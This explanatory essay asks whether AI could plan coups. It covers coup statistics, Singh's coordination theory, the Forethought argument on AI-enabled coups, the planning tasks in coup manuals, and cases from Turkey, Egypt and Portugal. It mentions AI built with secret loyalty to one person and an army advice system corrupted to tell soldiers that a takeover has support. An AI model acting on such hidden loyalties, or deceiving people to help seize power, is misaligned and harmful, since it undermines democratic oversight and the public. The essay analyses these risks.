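# AI Systems as Staff Planners for Seizing State Power

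## What a coup is and why AI planning has become a question

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting government. Because a fairly small group has to act before the government can react, someone must work out beforehand who does what, and when. A few experienced officers have usually done this planning. Since 2025, researchers who study AI risks have asked whether AI could help with it or take it over, and how much that would change the risk of a coup.

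A staff planner is an officer who turns a commander's aim into tasks, timings, orders and contingencies. Planners normally draw up several candidate plans, called courses of action, each with its own forces, tasks and timing. The staff compares them, and the commander picks one. Armies use this routine every day for lawful purposes such as river crossings and flood relief. The routine is the same whatever the aim, so any army with a working staff already has people who could, in principle, plan a coup.

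### What counts as a coup

The definition above follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared fourteen earlier lists of coups and found that scholars had been counting different things. The word "illegal" excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general's advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008, which broke no law. "Overt" excludes plots and rumors, partly because governments sometimes invent a plot to justify a crackdown. The attempt must also come from inside the state, so the paper's list omits the fall of Uganda's Idi Amin, whom Tanzania's army drove out in 1979. The target must be the chief executive, so when Nepalese police rose up against their officers over poor food rations, it was a mutiny rather than a coup. A coup does not have to involve killing, and most are bloodless.

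A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to keep or expand their power, for example by shutting down parliament. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidate list because the leader carried them out. By one estimate, leaders attempted 148 self-coups between 1946 and the start of 2021, 38 of them in democracies.

Self-coups are harder to date than military coups. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gives Venezuela as the clearest case. The head of state there filled the courts and legislature with loyalists over many years. Many of the steps in such a process can be lawful, or arguably so, and people tend to agree that the old legal order has gone only near the end. The planning also differs, because a self-coup calls for lawyers and political tacticians at least as much as for officers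 who know how to move troops.

### How common coups are, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne began with 1,259 alleged coups and discarded nearly two thirds of them. The most common reasons were that they could find no evidence of the event, that nobody had made an open move, or that the event was really insurgent fighting. After a few additions, they had 457 attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters seized power and held it for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Attempts have become much rarer since the mid-1960s, but they don't seem any less likely to succeed. Of the last 18 in the original data, from 2003 on, 12 succeeded.

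The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American officials, cites Powell and Thyne's count of more than 490 coup attempts since 1950. A dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses the same dataset to report that coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024. The two counts end at different dates, but they suggest that about half of all attempts succeeded. The success rate has recently been higher in Africa, where Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, counted 11 successful coups and 5 failed ones between 2020 and December 2025.

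Niger had another coup attempt on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the military government across the capital for several hours before the defense ministry announced that it was back in control. Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) attributes the attempt to junior officers and frontline troops worn down by a war that their rulers had promised to win. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added it to their dataset and announced substantial revisions throughout, so every total here may change.

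The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a broader registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted ones and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54% succeeded, which is close to the narrower dataset's rate.

The success rate of one half covers only the coups that plotters felt confident enough to attempt. It excludes conspiracies abandoned before launch, and nobody knows how many of those there have been. An AI planner might turn some failures into successes. It might also persuade people with a grievance and no plan that they had a chance. If it mostly emboldened amateurs, there could be more attempts but a lower success rate, which anyone tracking only the rate would mistake for an improvement.

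### Battle, election or coordination game

How much a better plan would help depends on what determines whether a coup succeeds. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compares three ways of thinking about this.

If a coup is a kind of battle, the side with more troops, better weapons or better tactics wins, and a skilled planner matters a great deal. Ordinary military planning ability would then apply directly.

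A coup may work like an election within the armed forces. In that case, officers back the side they prefer, and the coup succeeds if enough of the armed forces want the government gone. Clever planning would be of limited help to a cause that most officers dislike.

Singh prefers to treat a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers may well have opinions about the government, but they dread fighting their own comrades and ending up on the losing side. So they try to guess which way everyone else will go, and go that way too. Davidson, who finds the theory fairly compelling, points out on AXRP that it explains how a minority can win. Soldiers who can't stand a government will still defend it as long as they believe the rest of the army will. They may also go along with a takeover that most of them oppose, if nobody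 appears to be resisting and it isn't safe to ask what others think.

Singh supports this with a formal model, a statistical analysis and several detailed studies of coups in Ghana, based on fieldwork there. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz credits the theory with explaining why most coups shed little blood and why plotters work so hard to control broadcasts. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, and controlling broadcasts makes sense if expectations, rather than firepower, decide the outcome. The Soviet coup attempt of 1991 is the hardest case for the rival views, because it failed even though the senior officers all supported it and a simple count of guns or of generals' votes would have predicted success.

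Rabinowitz still has doubts about the coordination view. Turkish plotters captured the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016, but their coup failed. In Ghana in 1967, the conspirators created a lot of confusion and discouraged high-level officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Rabinowitz reads this as a case where loyalty mattered more than coordination. Perhaps plotters can send a believable message only after the government has lost its legitimacy. If so, the officers' expectations mostly reflect their preferences, which gives the election view some support.

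These objections weaken the claim that messaging decides everything, but they don't show that a coup is a battle won by the better tactician, which is the kind of coup where an AI planner would be most dangerous. If Singh is even mostly right, a plan works largely by shaping what officers believe about one another. A timetable for moving troops is one part of that, and maybe not the hardest.

### The argument that brought AI into it

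Davidson set out the worry at length with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that this spreads power around. Advanced AI could remove this check if leaders replaced their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, or if developers built AI with a secret loyalty to one person. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it against everybody else. Strategic planning is one of the abilities that such a group could monopolize, along with weapons development, persuasion and cyber offense.

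The argument assumes AI far more capable than a model that can draft a decent operations order. The three authors have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, for a given amount of computing, and that can also run robots capable of replacing soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each thinking far faster than a person. One project could then put more labor into strategic planning than the entire world does now.

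They wrote that the capabilities of AI in early 2025 were "too limited to significantly assist with coups". Models have improved so quickly since then that this judgment can't settle the question for late 2026, but the stronger assumption about superhuman strategists can't be taken for granted either.

Forethought also distinguishes conventional coups from coups that use military AI. In a coup using military AI, autonomous drones and robots supply the force, so the plotter no longer has to win over any soldiers. Forethought regards this as an entirely new route to power and describes several versions, including a flawed chain of command and the hacking of robots already in service. In a conventional coup, people still seize power themselves. AI either makes the attempt more likely, by destabilizing society or weakening democratic accountability, or helps the plotters directly with strategy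 and information.

An AI staff planner belongs with the conventional coups. Its user gets a plan, and still needs the battalions.

Forethought expects strategic AI to help a conventional coup mostly through politics. A leader with sole access to it could win elections by large margins, pick the right allies, find loopholes in the law and dismantle checks and balances with a plausible excuse for each step. These abilities would help a self-coup far more than a sudden move by troops. For a military coup, Forethought imagines officers corrupting an AI advice system that most of the armed forces use, so that it tells everyone the takeover already has broad support. In that scenario, the AI helps the plotters mainly by changing what soldiers expect of each other, which is Singh's mechanism, and hardly at all through operational planning.

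### Doubts, several of them from the authors

The researchers who raised this concern write, in an appendix on strategy, forecasting and persuasion, that it is "not clear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans". They still consider the danger likely enough to recommend that developers share such abilities widely, so that no single group has them alone.

On AXRP, Davidson said that recent studies had surprisingly found AI systems to be close to the most persuasive humans, but still expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding or mathematics because of how AI systems learn. A computer can automatically check whether a program runs, thousands of times over. A political plan plays out in a complicated society, so a developer who wanted to train a system for it would have to build some substitute for that experience. History books contain the lessons only indirectly. This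 is a reason to expect planning to come later, but not to think it will stay out of reach.

The interviewer then asked whether exclusive access to excellent AI planning would be enough for a self-coup, without loyal AI systems throughout the army and the government. Davidson called that "a lot less clear". The obvious use for a brilliant AI adviser would be to get those loyal systems installed. Davidson thought a coup could work without such an adviser if the president already commanded an obedient robot army, because what to do next would be obvious. Davidson, one of the people most worried about AI-enabled coups, therefore puts much more weight on loyal force than on clever plans.

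This is only limited comfort, because Davidson was talking mainly about the United States, where soldiers strongly expect one another to uphold the constitution. Most coups happen in countries where that expectation is weaker, and a modest gain in competence may matter more there. AI also raises concerns about coups that are unrelated to planning. The Council on Foreign Relations guide, from July 2026, tells officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, because perceptions can drive outcomes and AI now helps to produce and spread propaganda and falsehoods.

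That leaves three empirical questions. The first is whether AI can plan as well as a competent staff officer working with poor information and a hostile opponent. The second is whether plotters lacked good planning. If past attempts mostly failed because officers stayed loyal, or guessed that others would, then a better planner doesn't address the main cause of failure. The third is what a plan requires of people. Officers have to receive their orders, keep them secret and carry them out while wondering what everyone else will do, and it is far from obvious how much of that a better plan can change.

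## The planning tasks described in coup manuals

A few books on how people overthrow governments read more or less like handbooks. *Coup d'État* (2016), the strategist Edward Luttwak's revision of his 1968 book, first explains when a coup is possible, then covers strategy, planning and execution. The defense analyst James Quinlivan writes in *Coup-Proofing* (1999) that the book has influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups, and that many reviewers wished Luttwak had not written it.

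The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte published the first of these manuals, a book on the technique of the coup, in 1931. Major D. J. Goodspeed compared six cases in *The Conspirators* (1962). Bruce Farcau, who lived through two coups in Bolivia during more than sixteen years as a political officer for the US State Department, drew on that experience in *The Coup* (1994). The manuals vary in quality. In *How to Stage A Military Coup* (2020), Aaron Gookins, an army major, reviewed a later manual co-written by a veteran of Britain's special forces and judged that it fell short of the step-by-step guide it promised to be.

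Luttwak and Farcau both learned much of what they knew by talking to people. Luttwak told Jon Baskin in a 2022 interview for The Point that his handbook grew out of a job as an oil consultant in the 1960s, which involved long conversations in Beirut with people who had carried out coups or lost their posts in them. Because participants are often unwilling to discuss a coup even long afterwards, Farcau drew his account from hundreds of encounters with soldiers and politicians in Latin America, some of them old friends. The published manuals therefore record only part of the knowledge, which mostly spreads by word of mouth.

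### Six kinds of work

The manuals divide the job differently, but the same tasks keep coming up.

The planner first has to judge whether conditions allow a coup at all. Political scientists split this into disposition, meaning whether anyone with the means has a motive, and opportunity, meaning whether they control enough of the state to try. Much of the evidence is public. As LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* explains, researchers can measure the political and institutional conditions that raise the risk, but they can't predict the date. One of the best predictors is especially easy to look up: Naunihal Singh, whose coordination theory came up earlier, found that an army that has already staged a successful coup is much more likely to try again, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

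The next task is to list the people and institutions that matter. An organization chart gives the posts, but it doesn't show which colonel despises the minister or whose opinion the other colonels wait to hear. One of Farcau's chapters is called "Trabajos", Spanish for "works", the traditional name for the stage in which plotters sound out fellow officers. Most of this task is conversation rather than research, and each conversation risks exposing the plot.

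Assigning forces is closer to ordinary staff work. *Edward N. Luttwak*, a page from his French publisher, Odile Jacob, lists among the handbook's questions how to classify the forces of law and order by their ability to intervene. A coup planner can't assume, as the planner of a lawful operation can, that units will follow orders, so the usual calculations of numbers and distances depend on a guess about whether they will obey.

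Timing a coup involves scheduling its parts and choosing the day. Luttwak holds that the parts have to happen at almost the same moment, which makes the timetable a scheduling problem of a kind that staffs and computers handle routinely. Choosing the day is harder. In 19FortyFive's *Is Russia Ripe for a Coup?*, the political scientist Alexander Motyl summarizes Luttwak's advice as waiting for a "satisfactory degree of penetration" of the army and police, because moving too early or too late is likely to fail. No formula can supply that threshold, so somebody has to decide how far to believe the promises that other officers have made.

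The planner must also prepare for setbacks. Kirkus Reviews' 1969 review, *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak*, notes that Luttwak lays down no rigid rules and keeps returning to circumstances that call for variation. But some setbacks leave no good alternative. In February 1936, junior officers occupied part of central Tokyo, hoping to replace the emperor's advisers with their own choices. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) describes a divided army leadership in which the coup's supporters were better placed than its opponents during the first hours. Then the emperor personally ordered the army to suppress the coup. No backup plan could have saved the rebels after that order, because they claimed to be acting for the emperor and regarded him as divine.

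The last task is writing the first announcements. Any competent press officer could draft them. Decrees and legal justifications are a separate writing job. According to Orbach, writers on coups had long stressed broadcasting stations, and Singh's original contribution was to argue that the content of the first broadcast also matters, because it affects what officers expect of one another. A good text therefore depends on knowing what those officers already believe and whose word they would trust. The task has also become less straightforward since 1968. A 2016 review of the revised edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État* notes that, in the internet age, controlling the central television station no longer gives anyone control of the news.

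The manuals don't sort their tasks by the type of information each one needs, but their descriptions suggest roughly the following.

| Task | Kind of work | Information it needs | Where that information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether conditions allow a coup | Research, then judgement | The economy, institutions, past coups, foreign ties, the mood of the army | Mostly public; the army's mood is in people's heads |
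| Listing the people and institutions that matter | Research, mostly by conversation | Formal powers; personal loyalties and influence | Formal powers are public or in state files; loyalties are in people's heads |
| Assigning forces | Staff calculation and judgement | Strength and readiness of units; whether they would obey | State files for the first; people's heads for the second |
| Setting the timing | Scheduling for the timetable, judgement for the date | How long each task takes; how firm the promises of support are | State files and professional experience; people's heads |
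| Preparing for things going wrong | Judgement | Likely reactions of rivals, the public and foreign governments | Partly in the public record; mostly in people's heads, or not yet decided |
| Planning the first announcements | Drafting and judgement | Political and legal language; what officers expect of each other | The language is public; the expectations are in people's heads |

A clever outsider with a good library could do most of the first task and draft a passable announcement. Staff officers have an advantage in the middle rows because they see readiness reports and know how long things really take. But every row also depends on information that only exists in people's heads. The entry "not yet decided" is an even harder limit because, if Singh is right, many officers won't know which side they will take until the day, and no research can find that out in advance.

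How well AI does the research, scheduling and drafting needs to be tested. Judging by the manuals, doing these tasks well would still leave the least documented part of the job undone, including work that relies on know-how people can't fully write down.

### Can technique replace politics?

Malaparte thought a small, well-trained team could take over a modern state whatever the political situation, because the job was technical. His model was the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917, which Leon Trotsky organized against Alexander Kerensky's government. Trotsky's tactics "would have been the same even if the Russian situation had been ...", Malaparte wrote in *Wolfgang Kapp*, a chapter of his 1931 book.

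The argument rests partly on the failure of revolutionaries to repeat Trotsky's success in 1919 and 1920. Much of Europe then seemed ripe for revolution, with weak governments and many people who wanted to overthrow them. Almost every country, as Malaparte put it, had a Kerensky in charge. Malaparte concluded that the revolutionaries lacked the technique. His conclusion is reasonable up to a point, since favorable conditions evidently don't produce a takeover by themselves.

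If the rest of Malaparte's argument is right, an expert planner is the most valuable member of any plot, and the planner's expertise can be used in other countries. Anyone who copied that expertise into a book or software would then endanger stable and unstable governments alike.

Malaparte's own chapter on Germany gives this view little support. In March 1920 troops under General von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin almost without resistance and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The legal government called a general strike as it left the city. Within a day Berlin had stopped working, many government clerks refused to recognize the new rulers, and by 17 March Kapp had given up. Malaparte treats this as a technical failure by plotters who mistook the ministries for the machinery of the state. Yet the strike worked because huge numbers of people were willing to join it, and Malaparte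 concedes that violence could not have sent them back to their jobs. Their willingness was a serious political condition, and Goodspeed identified another. In "The Coup" (1962), a review of *The Conspirators* in The Spectator, the historian David Caute reports that even without the strike the putsch would eventually have succumbed to French intervention, as the German general Hans von Seeckt had realized.

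Trotsky, by then in exile, answered Malaparte in a lecture to Danish students, *In Defence Of October* (Trotsky, 1932). He asked why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough, and what use Lenin's strategy, which was tied to Russian conditions, had been if Trotsky's tactics could succeed anywhere. By the autumn of 1917, peasant revolts had spread across roughly three quarters of the country's districts. Trotsky compared the revolutionary party to an obstetrician performing a Caesarean, and argued that no recipe could have delivered a revolution that Russia wasn't already carrying. He also complained that Malaparte had invented the dialogues in which "Trotsky" tells Lenin that an insurrection needs nothing but itself.

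As a Marxist, Trotsky had doctrinal reasons to deny having the universal technique that Malaparte credited him with, but the denial can't have been the most flattering position for him to take.

Trotsky saw some value in planning. He told the students that when the conditions were there, a party must not wait with its mouth open, and that success called for foresight and calculation as well as courage. On this view, an expert planner matters late in the process, and only in a country already close to upheaval.

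The reply fits revolutions better than coups. Trotsky required a rising class backed by the overwhelming majority of the people, but successful coups are not especially rare, and many have had no such backing. In The Spectator, Caute distinguishes the Serbian officers who replaced one king and ruling clique with another in 1903, without causing serious class conflict, from the Bolsheviks, whose attack on the Winter Palace was only the most dramatic moment of a revolution.

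Coups are very unevenly spread. About half the world's countries have had one since 1950, with Africa and then Latin America the most affected. If the ordinary staff skills that armies everywhere have were enough to stage a coup, coups should be spread much more widely. They may recur in the same countries because officers there have kept the know-how, but the Institute for Advanced Study favors the explanation that soldiers and some civilians come to regard a coup as an acceptable way of doing politics.

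### Luttwak's conditions

Luttwak had just read Malaparte when the idea for the handbook came up, and he took a position somewhere between the two. The book is about technique, but it begins with the conditions under which technique can work. 19FortyFive's summary lists three: only a small fraction of the population takes part in politics, foreign powers have limited influence over the country's internal affairs, and the state has a political center that plotters could seize. Kirkus Reviews also lists economic backwardness. More than fifty years after the first edition, Luttwak told Baskin that a passive population was an "essential condition" of success.

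In *Putin Must Change Direction or Face a Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2014), the Russian politician Vladimir Ryzhkov takes a different list of conditions from the same book: a deep and lasting economic crisis, a long unsuccessful war or serious diplomatic defeat, and chronic instability under a multiparty system. The three can't all be necessary everywhere, as Ryzhkov presents them, because the last would rule out coups in one-party states. They make more sense as shocks that weaken a state that would otherwise be hard to topple. The publisher of Luttwak's revised edition likewise advertises its new attention to stable democracies that have been through prolonged economic distress.

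Lists of preconditions for a coup are better at ruling countries out than at predicting coups. In 2014, Ryzhkov used Luttwak to warn of a coup in Russia. Motyl did the same in May 2022, finding every precondition in place and only a core of plotters missing, but three years later Vladimir Putin was still president. Even the countries ruled out are not all clear cases. According to The Moscow Times, no victor of the Second World War, including France, has since suffered a successful coup, but Caute, writing in The Spectator, thought the events that brought down the French government in 1958 belonged in a book about coups.

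In Luttwak's account, a planner's skill could decide whether a coup succeeds in a state run by a narrow circle from one capital, with a passive public. Where most people follow politics closely and many institutions share power, even a planner twice as skilled would still have almost no chance. If Luttwak is right, an AI planner would add most to the danger in states of the first kind.

Goodspeed studied six coup attempts, three of which succeeded, and concluded that a grasp of broad political strategy counts for more than clever military tactics. The most important judgement concerns the army, which must at least stay neutral. Motyl calls the Bolshevik operation in Petrograd meticulously planned, but in Goodspeed's account, as The Spectator retells it, the commander on the spot made about as many blunders as one person could in forty-eight hours. The operation still succeeded because Trotsky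 had read the larger situation correctly. Goodspeed also criticized Lenin for neglecting four of the ten recognized principles of war, including security and administration. Caute suspected Goodspeed of confusing a revolutionary with "a competent NATO staff officer".

Moscow offers some evidence that planning mattered. The Bolsheviks tried to take that city in the same weeks but, according to 19FortyFive, failed to neutralize the troops there and had to fight for weeks before winning. National conditions were the same, so local planning may have made the difference. The soldiers in Moscow may also have felt differently about the Bolsheviks, in which case the explanation would again be political.

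Studying a coup manual does not guarantee success. General Mohamed Oufkir, who led a failed plot against the Moroccan government in 1972, had reportedly studied Luttwak's book. Luttwak told Baskin that describing the coup as a "mechanical process" had also shown rulers how to block one, and that a contact in the Philippines had described using the book for that purpose. Coups had started to become less common a few years before the book came out, but Luttwak gives it some credit for the decline, while admitting that this sounds immodest.

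## Who planned past coups, inside and outside the chain of command

How hard a coup is to plan depends on who is planning it. In a chain-of-command coup, the top commanders order the takeover and the armed forces carry it out through normal military orders. In a factional coup, a group of officers or soldiers acts against its own commanders or works around them. A chief of the general staff already has a planning staff, a communications network and subordinates who attend the meetings he calls, and he may also have a lawful emergency plan to adapt. A group of colonels has to build substitutes for these in secret while still serving under the generals they plan to arrest.

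### One army that tried both

Turkish officers have planned coups both inside and outside the chain of command. *Praetorian Army in Action* (Esen 2020) counts four times that the armed forces toppled a civilian government (1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997) and three times that they tried and failed (1962, 1963 and 2016). The top commanders were behind the 1971, 1980 and 1997 interventions, and factions were behind the 1960 coup and all three failures.

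The 1960 Turkish coup took about five years to prepare. Junior officers in Ankara and Istanbul had formed a secret organization as early as 1955, and members in the army's personnel department helped get allies appointed to important posts. In 1959 they approached Cemal Gürsel, the commander of the land forces, who gave them tacit support but did not join. They presented him as their leader anyway when they carried out the coup. The general commanding the Third Army in Erzurum refused to go along with the coup until he heard that Gürsel was in charge.

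In 1971 Turkey's top commanders needed only a few meetings and a memorandum to bring down the government. The chief of the general staff, Memduh Tağmaç, knew from the intelligence agency that radical officers were preparing their own coup. He called the senior generals together, which someone in his post could do without alarming the politicians. Then he and the commanders of the army, navy and air force signed the memorandum, which demanded a new government, and state radio broadcast it. The prime minister resigned the same day. Esen notes that the generals did not need to act at night or use force.

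The comparison is slightly too favorable to the generals, because they were asking for less. Parliament stayed open in 1971, and a civilian became prime minister. The generals also had to agree with one another. The air force commander wanted to intervene well before Tağmaç did, and the memorandum was a compromise between them. The commanders mainly had to bargain with a handful of equals, whereas the plotters of 1960 had spent years finding out whom they could trust.

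### Success rates by rank

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Singh sorts the attempts by their leaders' position. Coups from the top usually involve generals. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and anyone from a private to a captain can lead one from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts, 238 succeeded, and 197 came from the middle or the bottom. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's findings, the chance of success rises with the ringleaders' rank.

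*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that "elite officers" succeeded in 76.4% of theirs and "combat officers" in 29%. That is about 146 successes in 191 attempts for elite officers and 83 in 286 for combat officers. The overall success rate of about one half is therefore an average of two very different rates.

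Albrecht and colleagues label a coup "elite-officer" if its plotters already belonged to the political elite, for instance as defense minister, head of a service or member of a ruling junta, and "combat-officer" if they didn't. Rank alone doesn't determine the label. According to another researcher's data, 49 of the combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 of the elite-officer coups had none. Some elite-officer coups also aren't chain-of-command coups, such as when a junta member turns on a colleague. Still, nearly every chain-of-command coup falls in the elite-officer group and most factional coups fall in the other, so the figures are a fair rough guide.

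Better planning might seem to explain the gap, because generals have staffs. But in most armies majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels do the bulk of the staff work, and they are the people who lead coups from the middle. If skill at writing plans decided the outcome, these officers ought to do rather well. (The combat-officer group also includes sergeants and lieutenants, who have much less training of this sort, so the argument isn't watertight.)

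Authority is at least as good an explanation. Singh holds that low-ranking officers lack the "soft power" to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Officers are used to the army doing what the chief of staff orders, so they have reason to believe a chief of staff who announces that the army has taken over, but if a colonel announces it, they have to wonder who else is involved. In Turkey's 1963 attempt, officers saw that the announcement carried the name of Talat Aydemir, a retired colonel, and concluded that the coup had little backing. Many refused to join.

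Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, suggests a simpler explanation for the gradient, that higher-ranking officers command more troops and weapons. If so, the gradient would fit the battle theory of coups as well as it fits the coordination theory. The failed Soviet coup of 1991 counts against this explanation, but one case can't settle a statistical question.

Part of the gap may also come from what the two groups attempt and when. Albrecht and colleagues describe elite-officer coups as struggles inside a ruling coalition, which usually leave most of that coalition in place. Coups by combat officers threaten the whole coalition, so more people have something to lose if they succeed. Senior officers can also often wait for a good moment, while plotters lower down tend to act because they are about to be caught or thrown out of the army. Aydemir's first attempt, in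 February 1962, began when the government forcibly retired him and his associates.

The rank figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Individual cases help more because they show who wrote the plan and what other advantages the plotters had.

### Turkey, 1980

The Turkish military had been considering a coup since 1978 and had set up a committee to work on it, according to Daily Sabah (2016). The chief of the general staff, Kenan Evren, then consulted the senior commanders much as he might have for any other operation. Uçar (2026) follows these consultations almost day by day in *12 Eylül 1980 Askerî Darbesi Öncesinin Son Demokratik Hükûmeti Dönemi Ordu-Hükûmet İlişkileri*, a study of relations between the army and the last government before the 1980 coup.

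On 13 December 1979 Evren met the army and corps commanders at a headquarters in Istanbul and asked them to say openly what should be done about the political violence in the country. One general and a few supporters wanted to take over at once, arguing that people were dying every day they waited. Most thought it was too early. Evren proposed sending the politicians a letter of warning instead, and between 22 and 26 December he obtained the commanders' agreement through visits and telephone calls, which few factions could have done across an army.

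The letter let the commanders do openly some of what a faction has to do in secret. Mehmet Ali Birand, a journalist whose account Uçar uses, saw it mainly as a way to test the reactions of the parties, the press and the president. It also showed the rest of the army that the commanders were in control and ready to intervene, which would discourage anyone planning to act on their own. When the president asked what would happen if the politicians ignored the warning, Evren answered that as a last resort the army would step in and close parliament. The prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, feared a coup, so he had the service commanders' terms extended in the hope of keeping their cooperation.

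Evren's group of generals told the head of state that it might shut down parliament, then went on preparing for more than eight months. A faction outside the chain of command would have been arrested for such a warning. The generals set a date of 11 July 1980, postponed the coup when the government survived a vote of confidence, and took power on 12 September, according to Daily Sabah. They could delay for two months without much fear of being exposed.

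Much of the detail about the commanders' meetings comes from the memoirs of Evren, who had good reason to present the coup as the reluctant decision of a united army. The army was less united than that, and the general in charge of martial law in Adana later complained that nobody had asked his opinion before the letter went out in the armed forces' name. But Evren needed only enough support among the generals to ensure that no one with troops would refuse an order.

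### Egypt, 1952

The Free Officers, a secret group in the Egyptian army, had no such position. Albrecht and colleagues class the group's July 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led it, although a general, Mohammed Naguib, took part.

Naguib was one of the few senior officers who had distinguished themselves in the 1948 war in Palestine. Before the coup, the Free Officers ran him for president of the officers' club, and he beat the candidates King Farouk personally backed. Farouk took the result as evidence of a conspiracy in the officer corps, "as indeed it was", in the words of History Today's *The Abdication of King Farouk*. Perhaps more importantly, the result showed officers that many of their colleagues were willing to defy the king, without anyone having to take the risk of asking.

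The king's efforts to regain control forced the plotters to act. They believed that informers had infiltrated the group and that they would soon be arrested. They seem to have decided on the coup early on 22 July, and they moved at midnight. About 200 officers and 3,000 troops took over army headquarters and arrested the senior commanders. The group may have prepared a good deal beforehand, but less than a day passed between the decision and the coup, too little time for much new staff work.

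The CIA's *The Military Coup in Egypt*, written on 23 July 1952, names Naguib as the leader of the revolt, describes him as a popular war hero, and does not mention Nasser in its summary of the leadership. If foreign intelligence officers thought Naguib led the coup, many Egyptian officers probably did too, which would have given a colonel's plot some of the authority of a general's. Naguib played the same role for the Free Officers as Gürsel did for the Turkish plotters eight years later, but unlike Gürsel, he was involved in the plot.

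### Portugal, 1974

Portugal comes closer to an experiment than either of these cases. Soldiers rose against the dictatorship on 16 March 1974 and failed. Forty days later, on 25 April, soldiers from the same army overthrew the same government within a day. Between the two attempts, Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho wrote a detailed plan.

The movement behind Portugal's April 1974 coup began as a dispute about careers. In July 1973 the government made it easier for conscript officers to join the permanent officer corps, and the career officers, who had studied for four years to get there, felt cheated. In *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS*, the historian Irene Pimentel (2024) describes how the dispute became a conspiracy, partly through votes. At a meeting in December 1973, a coup got 11 votes and continued legal protest got 173. At a meeting in Cascais on 5 March, 112 of the 197 officers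 present approved a political program, and the meeting backed preparations for a coup. The officers also voted on which generals they wanted to lead them, choosing Francisco Costa Gomes first and António de Spínola second.

The government dismissed both generals on 15 March, after they stayed away from a ceremony of loyalty. The next day, a group of Spínola's supporters set out from the town of Caldas da Rainha. Some historians think Spínola's followers wanted to take over the movement, while others think somebody wanted them out of the way. The movement's coordinating committee had no control over the rising, and many of its members refused to take part. Otelo took part but escaped arrest.

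Otelo then spent three weeks on the new plan, which filled 26 sheets of paper, according to the University of Coimbra's *The Plan That Changed Everything*. He finished it by 15 April. Another organizer, Garcia dos Santos, remembered it as a textbook military operation, with an operations order, a communications annex, timings and passwords. In Notícias ao Minuto's *25th of April. The odds of the coup and why the 25th*, Otelo recalls putting the chance of success at 80%. His colleague Vítor Alves had hoped to hear 20%. Vítor Crespo, who represented the navy at the command post, thought the coup would probably fail and moved his family to a friend's house.

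It is tempting to give the plan the credit, but a good deal else had changed:

- The April coup had most of the movement behind it. The March rising was the work of one group within it, and that group had been preparing a military plan too, so the contrast isn't simply between a planned coup and an unplanned one.
- The March failure taught the officers to be much more careful about secrecy, and Otelo called a meeting on 24 March to go over what had gone wrong.
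- The government believed that it had beaten Spínola's faction and that the danger was over, which, as Otelo put it, gave it peace of mind.
- In March the prime minister, Marcello Caetano, had sat out the rising at an air force base. In April, on the advice of the head of the secret police, he went to a barracks in the middle of Lisbon that Pimentel likens to a dead end. The rebels were listening to the call.

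The secret police also helped the plotters, mostly by neglect. They had tapped telephone calls among the conspirators in November and January, but they were trained to pursue civilians, and a senior official objected to spying on officers who were fighting alongside the police in Africa. The government had also told them to watch for a coup from the far right. On the afternoon of 24 April, the police reported unusual movements at a cavalry school. The undersecretary for the army wasn't worried, nobody acted, and hours later the head of the secret police told the defense minister that he could sleep soundly.

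Parts of the plan failed. A captain who had promised two companies backed out the evening before the coup, and troops from his regiment turned up on the government's side. The government had more trouble getting its orders obeyed. The captain of a frigate was ordered to shell the rebels from the river, but an officer on board, supported by the crew, refused to fire. In a street near the waterfront, a brigadier ordered a junior officer to shoot Captain Salgueiro Maia, who had come forward with a white handkerchief to negotiate. The officer refused, and so did a tank gunner when the brigadier repeated the order. António Rosado da Luz, a captain on the rebel side, later counted this as one of only two moments when the two sides came close to "starting the war".

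Otelo's timetable brought Maia's column to that street, but no one could have predicted from it whether the gunner would fire. He may have refused because he sympathized with the rebels, because he didn't want to kill a fellow soldier, or because he thought the government had already lost. Putting troops in so many places at once would have strengthened that last belief, so the plan probably helped. The two attempts differed in too many ways to determine how much.

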